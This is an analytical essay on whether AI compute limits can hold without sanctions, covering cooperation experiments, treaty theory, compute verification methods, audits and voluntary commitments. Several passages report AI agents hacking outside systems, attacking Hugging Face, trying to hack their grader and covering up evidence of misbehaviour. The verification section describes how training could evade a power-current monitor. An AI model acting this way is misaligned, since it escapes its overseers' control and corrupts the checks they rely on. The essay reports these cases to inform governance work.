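Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the effect of an uncertain threshold on 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip earned €0.05 for each member of the group. If the group bought too few, each member lost €15.

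When the threshold was known to be 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. All ten avoided it when the threshold was known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, no group avoided the loss, and the average purchase fell from 151 chips to 77. These groups had proposed higher targets than the groups with a known threshold and had pledged slightly more.

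In both groups that knew the threshold and missed it, one player had given far less than promised. A group that aims for exactly the required total has no margin for even one defector.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then varied the width of the range. One more €1 chip is worth

15 ÷ width + 0.05 euros

to the player who buys it. This exceeds the price only if the range is narrower than about 15.8 chips.

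| Threshold | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the total | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down where the theory predicted, when the range of possible thresholds was between 10 and 20 wide. The results for the known threshold and the widest range match the 2012 results exactly and seem to come from the same groups, so the new evidence comes from the thirty groups with ranges in between.

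In these games the players knew the odds. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014), in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, also tried a game in which nobody knew them. A student in another room, who did not know the purpose, spread 52 balls over 13 possible thresholds however they chose, and a ball drawn at the end set the threshold. Groups did worse with an uncertain threshold than with a known one, and worst when they did not know the odds.

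*Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that other researchers have found no significant difference between known and unknown odds. It also reports that people take too much from a shared stock when they do not know at what point it will collapse. The shared-stock experiments are closer to an AI cap, under which companies would take less of something instead of paying into a fund.

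Astrid Dannenberg helped run all the University of Magdeburg experiments described here, from 2011 to 2014. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a more independent test from Australia, in which 240 people played the ten-round game with pledges. Halfway through, some groups received a warning that narrowed the range.

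| What players knew about the threshold | Average paid per group | Groups that paid at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 9 of 10 |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 3 of 10 |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 4 of 10 |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 7 of 10 |

The precise warning seems to have helped, although with ten groups per condition, the rise from three to seven could be due to chance. Only two of the groups that received that warning paid the $132 needed to be safe, or just $22 per player.

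People also cooperated more than the theory predicts for self-interested players. Those facing the widest range paid $101 per group, compared with a predicted $11 or so. Uncertainty reduced their cooperation but did not eliminate it. If harm rose gradually, every payment would do some good, but a group that pays most of what is needed to avoid a sudden catastrophe still suffers it.

### Why do states break treaties?

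Legal scholars and political scientists have argued about whether treaties need penalties. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states seldom break treaties deliberately, because governments negotiate terms that suit them and reconsidering every promise each time it came due would waste much effort. They attributed most breaches to ambiguous wording, a shortage of money or trained officials, or the time it takes to change an economy. They therefore recommended reporting, technical help and talks with governments that fall behind. Their view became known as the management school.

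George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance is high largely because most treaties require little. Almost every driver would obey a speed limit of 200 kilometres an hour, even without police. They judged a treaty by its *depth*, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. Their view, known as the enforcement school, is that states can gain more by cheating on deeper treaties, so the penalties must be larger to cancel that gain.

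The two schools describe different versions of the threshold game. When players know the threshold, they gain nothing from a breach, so most breaches are mistakes or failures of capacity, and help is a sensible response. When the threshold is uncertain, players gain from a breach, and technical help does not change that. Under the Kyoto Protocol, Greece fit the first case because its system for measuring emissions was faulty, and Canada fit the second because it considered its target too expensive.

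A high rate of compliance with a treaty may mean that states keep difficult promises or that they make only easy ones. To tell which, researchers need to estimate what states would have done without the treaty. They need the same kind of estimate for an AI company, which may promise to stay below a limit it had no plans to reach.

### Penalties without a world police force

Parties to an agreement can also punish one another. Lohse and Waichman (2020), in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, divided students into "generations" of three and gave each student €10. If a generation gave up €15 in total, the next one received money and a turn of its own, but the givers got nothing back. Without punishment, 14% of the later generations received their money. That share rose to 33% when members of a generation could pay to reduce one another's earnings,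 but most later generations still received no money.

Punishing someone leaves the punisher worse off but benefits the whole group, so it creates a second temptation to free ride, as *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations* explains. Punishment also depends on good information. In *Consensual punishment does not promote cooperation in the six-person prisoner's dilemma game*, players could agree to punish offenders, but this did not increase cooperation when they had unreliable information about who had cheated.

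Elinor Ostrom, who won the 2009 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics, studied communities that had managed shared pastures, fisheries, forests and irrigation canals, some of them for centuries. She found that lasting arrangements tend to share eight features, which Garrido-Merchán (2026) lists in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*. One is that the monitors are users or answer to the users. Another is *graduated sanctions*, which are mild for minor offences and heavier for more serious ones.

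The Swiss village of Törbel, one of Ostrom's cases, has had a limit on scale since 1517. Nobody may send more cows to the summer pasture than they can feed over the winter. Neighbours can easily count cows, and the official who fined offenders could keep half the money.

A small fine will not stop a determined cheat, but it can reassure everyone else. Many people are willing to cooperate if they think others will, but they dislike being "the sucker", as Dannenberg and colleagues put it. Even a small fine shows the offender that someone is watching and the neighbours that cheats get caught.

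Ostrom's villages used sanctions even though no outside ruler enforced their rules, so they are not evidence that limits hold without sanctions. The villagers also met often and needed the same pasture to survive. Garrido-Merchán applies Ostrom's principles to AI projects such as data cooperatives and publicly funded computing, whose members also want to maintain a shared resource. Rival AI companies have much less reason to want one another to succeed.

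William Nordhaus proposed a *climate club* in 2015. Members would adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He simulated the choices of 15 regions and found that without the tariff no effective club lasted. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to bring in nearly every region. At $100 a tonne, even a 10% tariff was too low to do so, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect of a deeper agreement.

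When nature provides no sharp penalty for exceeding a limit, a club can create one by restricting trade with non-members. In the ten-player game with the uncertain threshold, a player who withholds 20 units gains a net 14, so a loss of more than 14 would make it better to contribute. Barrett explains the ozone treaty's ban on trade with non-members in the same way. But a tariff has no effect until enough members impose it, so a world with no club is also stable. A club therefore has to start with enough members that outsiders would be hurt by losing their trade.

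### Applying the game to AI

For AI, the payment into the fund corresponds to the computing power or capability that a company or country gives up, and the catastrophe corresponds to loss of control or whatever other disaster lies beyond the threshold.

The small number of leading AI developers makes it easier for a limit to enforce itself. In the example with a range from 100 to 200, suppose each player contributes an equal share of the 200 that guarantees safety. With ten players, full contributions benefit everyone if each would otherwise lose more than 20, but the arrangement enforces itself only if each would lose at least 100. Any loss between 20 and 100 leaves them in the prisoners' dilemma. With four players, the dilemma covers only losses between 50 and 100, and with two it disappears. A limit that involved only the United States and China would therefore have a great advantage over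 one that needed nearly two hundred countries.

This advantage shrinks if smaller developers can catch up, as they can when algorithms improve. An AI limit is also easier for one party to ruin. If one country emits too much carbon dioxide, others can make up for it by cutting more, but if a single uncontrolled model is enough to cause a disaster, nobody else's restraint can compensate. If each developer has a 95% chance of keeping to the limit, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is about 90% for two developers but only about 60% for ten.

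Uncertainty about where the threshold lies does the most to keep a limit from enforcing itself. The proposed compute caps span a wide range, and nobody can estimate how likely the danger is to begin at any given point within it. Pachocki's range for pretraining loss is much narrower, but it can deter only those who believe it is correct.

AI risk may have no sharp threshold. Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016) showed in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?* that the shape of the curve relating contributions to risk strongly affects whether cooperation is feasible. If AI risk rises smoothly with capability, each small step past a limit adds only a little danger, so fear of that danger will not keep anyone to an exact limit.

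An early warning could narrow the uncertainty, as it did in the Australian experiment, but it may not come. *A safe governance space for humanity* (Fisher and Sandberg, 2022) includes unaligned AI among the global risks that arise in tightly connected systems, which can change suddenly with little or no warning.

Crossing the line may also bring a large private gain, which Barrett's game leaves out. Suppose two developers know the threshold, and crossing it has some chance of causing a disaster in which each loses 100. If there is no disaster, a developer that crosses alone gains 30 and its rival loses 20 by falling behind. If both cross, neither gains a lead, and the chance of disaster is the same as if only one had crossed. The table gives the average result for one developer.

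| Chance of disaster | Own choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Hold back | 0 | −28 |
| 10% | Cross | +17 | −10 |
| 30% | Hold back | 0 | −44 |
| 30% | Cross | −9 | −30 |

At 10%, crossing is better whatever the rival does, so both cross and both end up worse off than if they had held back. At 30%, each prefers to hold back if the other does, and the limit can enforce itself. The dividing line is where the possible gain balances the possible loss:

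30 × (1 − *p*) = 100 × *p*, so *p* = 30 ÷ 130 ≈ 23%.

The numbers are invented, but disagreement about the risk matters as much as the risk. If one developer puts the chance of disaster at 30% and the other at 10%, the second will cross the limit, and the first, expecting this, will cross it too. Doubling the prize to 60 raises the dividing line to 37.5%. Evidence that convinced both developers that the risk is high could deter them as a sanction would.

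Even then, it remains an equilibrium for both developers to cross the limit. A company that thinks AI could kill everyone may still race if it expects a rival to build the dangerous system anyway. A penalty could help it trust the rival to stop, but proof that the rival has stopped might be enough. A company that considers the danger remote would need a penalty or a reward to stop.

A government that cheats on a trade agreement expects retaliation the next year, and this can keep it honest without any court. AI differs from this and most of the other problems that game theorists use to explain treaties, because a developer that gained a decisive lead might never face retaliation. Dividing an agreement into smaller steps would help, because each side could stop restraining itself as soon as the other cheated, before anyone's lead became decisive. In a later experiment, which Hurlstone and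 colleagues describe, Milinski's group gave players an intermediate target halfway through the game, and this modestly improved their chances of reaching the final one.

The leading AI companies would also have to hold back first. In Tavoni's unequal groups, rich players made success more likely by giving more early on. This cost them a few euros and left them no poorer than the rest, whereas a leading AI company that holds back may lose its lead for good.

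Finally, the students in the ten-round games saw after every round exactly how much each of the others had paid, whereas AI developers cannot see one another's training runs in such detail.

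## How would anyone know that an AI limit had been crossed?

A government that can fine offenders heavily can afford to miss some of them. Suppose a company would gain 20 by exceeding a limit. If exposure costs it 100, a one-in-five chance of detection cancels the gain. Without a fine, exposure might cost only 25 in lost customers and goodwill, and the chance of detection has to be

20 ÷ 25 = 80%.

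Detection also matters to companies that want to comply, since many would hold back only if they could see their rivals doing the same.

Gases are easier to monitor than computation. Scientists detected the illegal CFC-11 by measuring the open air far from the factories, so they did not need access to sites in China. Computation happens inside private buildings, and the chips used to train a forbidden model may have been handling customer requests the day before. The finished model does not show how many FLOP were used to train it. Inspectors therefore have to rely on indirect evidence such as chips, electricity use, data traffic and company records.

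### What outsiders can see

Few companies make advanced AI chips, so a register could record each chip's movement from the factory to the data centre. Negotiators would first have to decide which chips to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify international AI agreements, covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether anyone could break an agreement with ordinary gaming hardware.

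A register of chip owners would not show who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates owners from users because some developers rent most of their computing from other companies. Watching only the famous developers would also miss much of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google's lab and Meta's was probably still under half.

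Spending figures are public for some companies, but they are too coarse. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29,000 H100 chips for 100 days, or 2,400 hours. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, it costs

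29,000 × 2,400 × $2 ≈ $140 million,

which is 1.4% of that quarter's bill. Nobody could find it in the published accounts.

Satellites and electricity meters work better for large sites. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so 29,000 of them need about 40 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes. A site that size has a substation and rows of cooling equipment, which are visible from above. But a photograph cannot show whether the chips inside are training a model or serving customers. And if training methods keep improving sixfold a year, training the same model would take about 800 chips by the end of 2028, which would draw about one megawatt, no more than many factories use.

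### Checking what the chips are doing

Chips could report on their own work, as Aguirre's plan requires. But China has little reason to trust a report from a chip that Americans designed, and the United States has little reason to trust a chip that Chinese engineers could have tampered with. Several researchers therefore want to measure the work from outside the chip.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a coil to sense the current flowing to a chip and recorded 23.4 hours of the chip idling, running models and training them. He then fitted a statistical model to the permitted work (idling and running models) so that it would flag anything that looked different. An inspector doesn't need examples of cheating to use this method.

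The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. In one test, he alternated training with permitted work to hide it. The monitor caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could reduce this number by ignoring isolated alarms, because a large training run uses thousands of chips at once.

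The method depends on a recording that contains all the permitted activity and nothing else. If the recording leaves out idling, the monitor raises an alarm almost constantly when the chip is idle, and the mistake is obvious. But if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is making the recording, the monitor may treat training as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors would have to control the recording session closely.

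*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another method, in which an inspector stores a timestamped *hash* of all the data going in and out of a cluster. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the data itself. The inspector can later pick a period and ask the operator to show that the work it declared matches the stored hashes. The operator's data from other periods stays secret. The proposal does not cover chips the operator never declared.

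Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer. The company running the model commits to it in advance and attaches a proof to each response. Anthropic suggests such proofs could help verify compliance with pacing rules. The proofs could show that customers were getting the model a company had registered, but not what the company was doing with its other chips.

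On-site inspection is the most mature option. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections of data centres and chip storage sites as usable now, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency combines inspections with cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. But inspections take a lot of labour and leave gaps between visits. The strictest AI audit yet described adds short-notice visits, continuous monitoring and the destruction of sample chips to examine their insides, but its proponents considered it "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

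Verification tools mostly determine how much computing could continue under a limit. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, because it is much easier to check that a data centre is off than to check what its customers are running. Better tools would allow the customers' work to resume.

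### Audited compute accounts

Within a single country, companies could regularly publish accounts of how they use their compute and have an outside auditor check them, as in Larsen and Dean's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures*. These accounts could help show whether a company had exceeded a limit such as the 15% cap on capabilities research.

Lifland (2026) writes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that an auditor must check that the compute in the accounts went where the company reported, and make sure that there is no compute outside the accounts. Lifland thinks nearly every way of pacing AI depends on both. For example, a rule that made a company wait before using a new model in its own research would achieve little if the company could run the model on chips the auditor did not know about.

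Under Larsen and Dean's plan, the company first logs every job. Each entry gives the type of chip, the hours it ran, the time and the user. For research, the log also links to the code, the data, and any further jobs or AI agents the job started. For work that runs a model, the log records the model and the number of tokens, and includes transcripts unless the customer's contract rules out keeping them.

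Staff and AI classifiers then sort the jobs and convert the hours on different chips into a common unit. "Capabilities" includes anything that makes AI more capable, even if it also improves safety. Larsen and Dean admit that they have no crisp definition and that there are many borderline cases. Their example of a finished account looks like this:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
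| Serving customers, where the results also feed into training | 2% |
| Serving customers otherwise | 19% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% |
| Idle chips | 7% |

The 2% counts towards capabilities, which brings that total to 66%.

The company might publish its account every two weeks, together with the method, the estimated error and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as harmless to pace, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. Suppose that 10% of this compute really went to capabilities. The chance that at least one of the 30 projects is a misclassified one is

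1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%.

If only 2% is misclassified, the chance is 45% for one account but 95% over five. A reader still has to recognise the project from the company's description.

Larsen and Dean want companies to publish the accounts where a false statement has consequences. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then moving to financial filings or a dedicated law. Companies would then face a penalty for lying about compute, even if there were none for using too much of it. Chief executives would also have a reason to check the figures before signing them.

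Larsen and Dean do not think the basic version of the proposal is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under a cap would be under pressure to get around it. They worry most about computing done elsewhere and research placed in the wrong category, both of which they say can happen without deliberate deceit. Employees could also hide work from their managers. With additional checks, Larsen and Dean think auditors could keep the error to about 6%, even if a company tried hard to mislead them.

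If that means 6% of a company's total compute, one that reported using 15% for capabilities research could really be using 21%. That would still be down by two-thirds from 64%, so the error is tolerable for a cap on the share, but it would defeat a ban on large training runs. For a company with a million H100s, 6% is 60,000 chips, enough for 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, which is more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed.

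Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where compute goes. In a first, partial account, the company estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026 and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

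Those estimates are shares of research compute, so they do not show whether Anthropic would meet a 15% cap on its total. If all research except safety counted as capabilities, the answer would depend on how much of the company's compute went to research. If research took half, capabilities would use 47% of the total, far over the cap. If it took 15%, they would use 14%, just under the cap. The estimates also cover only one week and come from the company itself.

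### Evaluators inside companies

An auditor working inside a company can see unpublished information. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment staff. METR's study of the company in autumn 2026 was an early trial of this arrangement.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time workers spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let the team use its models for free for the work.

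The evaluators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Including other developers' models lowered the estimated speed-up to 1.4 times.

Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic could remove any non-public information and did so for "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could share its overall conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without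 revealing the redacted information. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could speed up other AI developers. The concern is fair, because publishing better training methods would defeat the purpose of a slowdown. But keeping the details private also means that the public has to trust METR, which in turn has to trust the data it received.

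The case for giving outsiders access is strongest when a company is close to a limit. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which someone with only the public report would have had little reason to suspect.

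Outsiders can still argue over what the estimate means. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share of the speed-up at under half, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more computing for experiments. He uses a formula in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If AI doubles the effective labour and nothing else changes, progress is 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46 times as fast. The speed of progress doubles only if research compute doubles too. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but training compute is not the same as compute for experiments. Regular accounts of compute use would help to settle the dispute, which matters because Tadepalli's answer supports limits on research compute.

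In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". Many evaluations are much less thorough. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on one interview and on test scores and questionnaire answers from Anthropic. It had ten working days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it.

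Evaluators can also create security risks. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but the incidents will concern a company with valuable secrets. METR also warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and urged companies to protect their monitoring tools as critical security equipment. Compute accounts are vulnerable too, because an AI agent might be able to alter the logs they depend on without any employee knowing.

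### When the training run is small

Many plans for international agreements assume that dangerous models need enormous clusters, which are hard to hide. Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP weakens that assumption. According to backslashN, the figure includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and it creates a problem for Plan A, a proposed international agreement. Plan A would make improvements in algorithms public because it assumes that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. Another commenter in the same discussion concluded that a pause could not last as long as the plan assumed.

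Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as he guesses it might have, an equally good model would take 10²⁶ FLOP even with this year's better methods. That requires a large data centre, so watching big clusters would still work for the strongest models until methods improve further.

A developer could also cheat by splitting the work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes one that does forbidden research on a small secret cluster, then uses the results in a large training run on monitored chips. Inspectors could review the methods and data in every large declared run. For instance, if the rules limited AI-written training text, inspectors could test the data for it. These reviews would not catch a developer that did both the research and the training in secret.

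Still, inventing a better method takes far more computing than using one. If Kaplan is right that frontier research needs vast numbers of experiments, a hidden cluster of a few thousand chips would probably be too small to advance the frontier, though it might be enough to reproduce a leader's discoveries. Monitoring the largest clusters would therefore slow the leaders more reliably than it would stop others from copying them.

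### What rival states could still check

An American audit of an American company would not reassure China, and the same is true in reverse. Each government would want evidence that it had gathered itself or that the other could not have faked. Satellite images provide such evidence for large buildings. Inspectors could count the chips inside if both governments let them in. Measurements of electric current and data traffic might eventually show whether the chips were doing the declared work, without either country having to trust the other's hardware.

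In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union made their first agreement to limit nuclear missiles. It restricted launchers, even though warheads do the damage, because satellites could count missile silos but could not see how many warheads each missile carried. The two countries also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. A comparable AI agreement would limit the number of chips in large data centres and leave domestic auditors to check the FLOP used in each training run.

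Such an agreement would need a margin for chips that nobody could find. If each government believed the other could hide 5,000 H100s, those chips could perform

5,000 × 3.4 × 10²¹ ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

in 100 days. The two governments could write a lower cap into the text, as MIRI's draft does, but neither could be sure that the other was keeping to it.

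## Have AI limits held without sanctions, and what could take the place of sanctions?

AI companies have kept some of their voluntary promises, mostly the ones that were easier to keep. The promises they made to governments in 2023 and 2024 carried no penalties, but they also didn't cap compute or how widely a company could deploy AI. Whether companies kept them is therefore only indirect evidence of whether a company would respect a limit that held it back.

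### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight promises to the White House. They agreed, for example, to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard unreleased models against theft and reward people who report flaws. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

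The average score was 53%. OpenAI passed 25 of the 30 tests, while Apple, which signed a year after the first group, passed four. All sixteen companies described what their models can do, which also helps them advertise. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared information with the government, and eleven companies published no adequate evidence of how they protect their models from theft.

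These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that protects its models well but keeps its methods secret gets no credit, even though secrecy may be part of protecting them. The scoring was generous elsewhere. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many because they had no product that generated either.

The scores also don't measure what the promises changed. OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without promising to, and Wang and colleagues want future signatories to report what they did differently. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The Forum's published advice on keeping such commitments may help, but its members also build the most advanced models and may have done much of the work anyway.

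At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and four more joined later. Each company would set its own cap by deciding what level of risk was intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risk below that level, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025).

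The twenty signatory companies had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Most fell short, and Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* reports that the highest grade the campaign group gave was a B-minus. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR later counted twelve published frameworks, which left eight signatories without one. None of the three Chinese signatories had published anything.

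Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken mostly from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The criteria are demanding, but a company that matched its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies' own choices explain much of the shortfall.

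All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" to describe drastic steps like pausing development, so an outsider could hardly prove a breach. Several also measure their risk against their competitors', so the first company to take a bigger risk loosens the limit for everyone else.

A company with a good safety framework also may not follow it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that outsiders often cannot tell whether companies follow their own rules. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 have promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance.

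Companies can also change their own commitments, and Stelling and colleagues found some that had become weaker without a clear explanation. In July 2026, Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. The Future of Life Institute published its own index the same week, with seven experts grading nine companies. The index found companies dropping earlier red lines, including bans on military use, according to Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026). Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic again came first, but that the industry as a whole did badly on threats to human survival. The institute campaigns for strict limits, so it judges companies by a demanding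 standard.

Canada had to give a year's notice before it could be released from its Kyoto target, but an AI company that has broken its own framework can return to full compliance overnight by rewriting it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title sounds more dramatic than the contents because Trump ordered federal agencies that day to call all artificial intelligence "super intelligence".

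Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up for their most advanced models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
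3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord creates no legal duties, has no penalty for a breach and names nobody to enforce it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the accord mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility.

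The outside auditor improves on the 2023 promises, which nobody was assigned to check. However, the auditor reports to the company's own board, and the public may never learn what it found. The accord also sets no numerical limits, so an auditor could conclude that a company's monitoring is poor, but not that its models or clusters are too large.

Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the 2023 promises and run two of the world's largest computing networks, are not among the six signatories, and neither is any Chinese company. The accord is too recent to have a record of compliance. Its fourth layer might matter because better monitoring does not help if the people in charge ignore it. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

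### Pacing, and fourteen days

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies in an open letter to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading companies stopped.

In 2026 more than 1,100 AI workers made a similar request in an open letter asking the US government to help pace the technology, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to news coverage collected by The AI Daily Brief. The companies could restrain themselves without a rule, but in a prisoners' dilemma it makes sense for each to want a rule that binds everyone and still not go first.

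In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. First, AI began to speed up its own development considerably at about the start of the summer. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked, and tried to hack the system that graded them. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

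His plan has three steps. First, each company would admit outside evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a second essay published on 30 November, proposes five principles for an American law, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. For perhaps the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Meanwhile, Anthropic will try a 14-day wait of its own.

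A waiting period slows research by less than its length, because researchers carry on with the previous model. Suppose the new model would make research *s* times as fast. In a wait of *W* days, researchers do work that would have taken them *W* ÷ *s* days with the new model, so they lose

*W* × (1 − 1 ÷ *s*) days.

| Waiting period | Time lost if the new model makes research 20% faster | Time lost if it makes research twice as fast |
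|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.3 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 10 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 15 days | 45 days |

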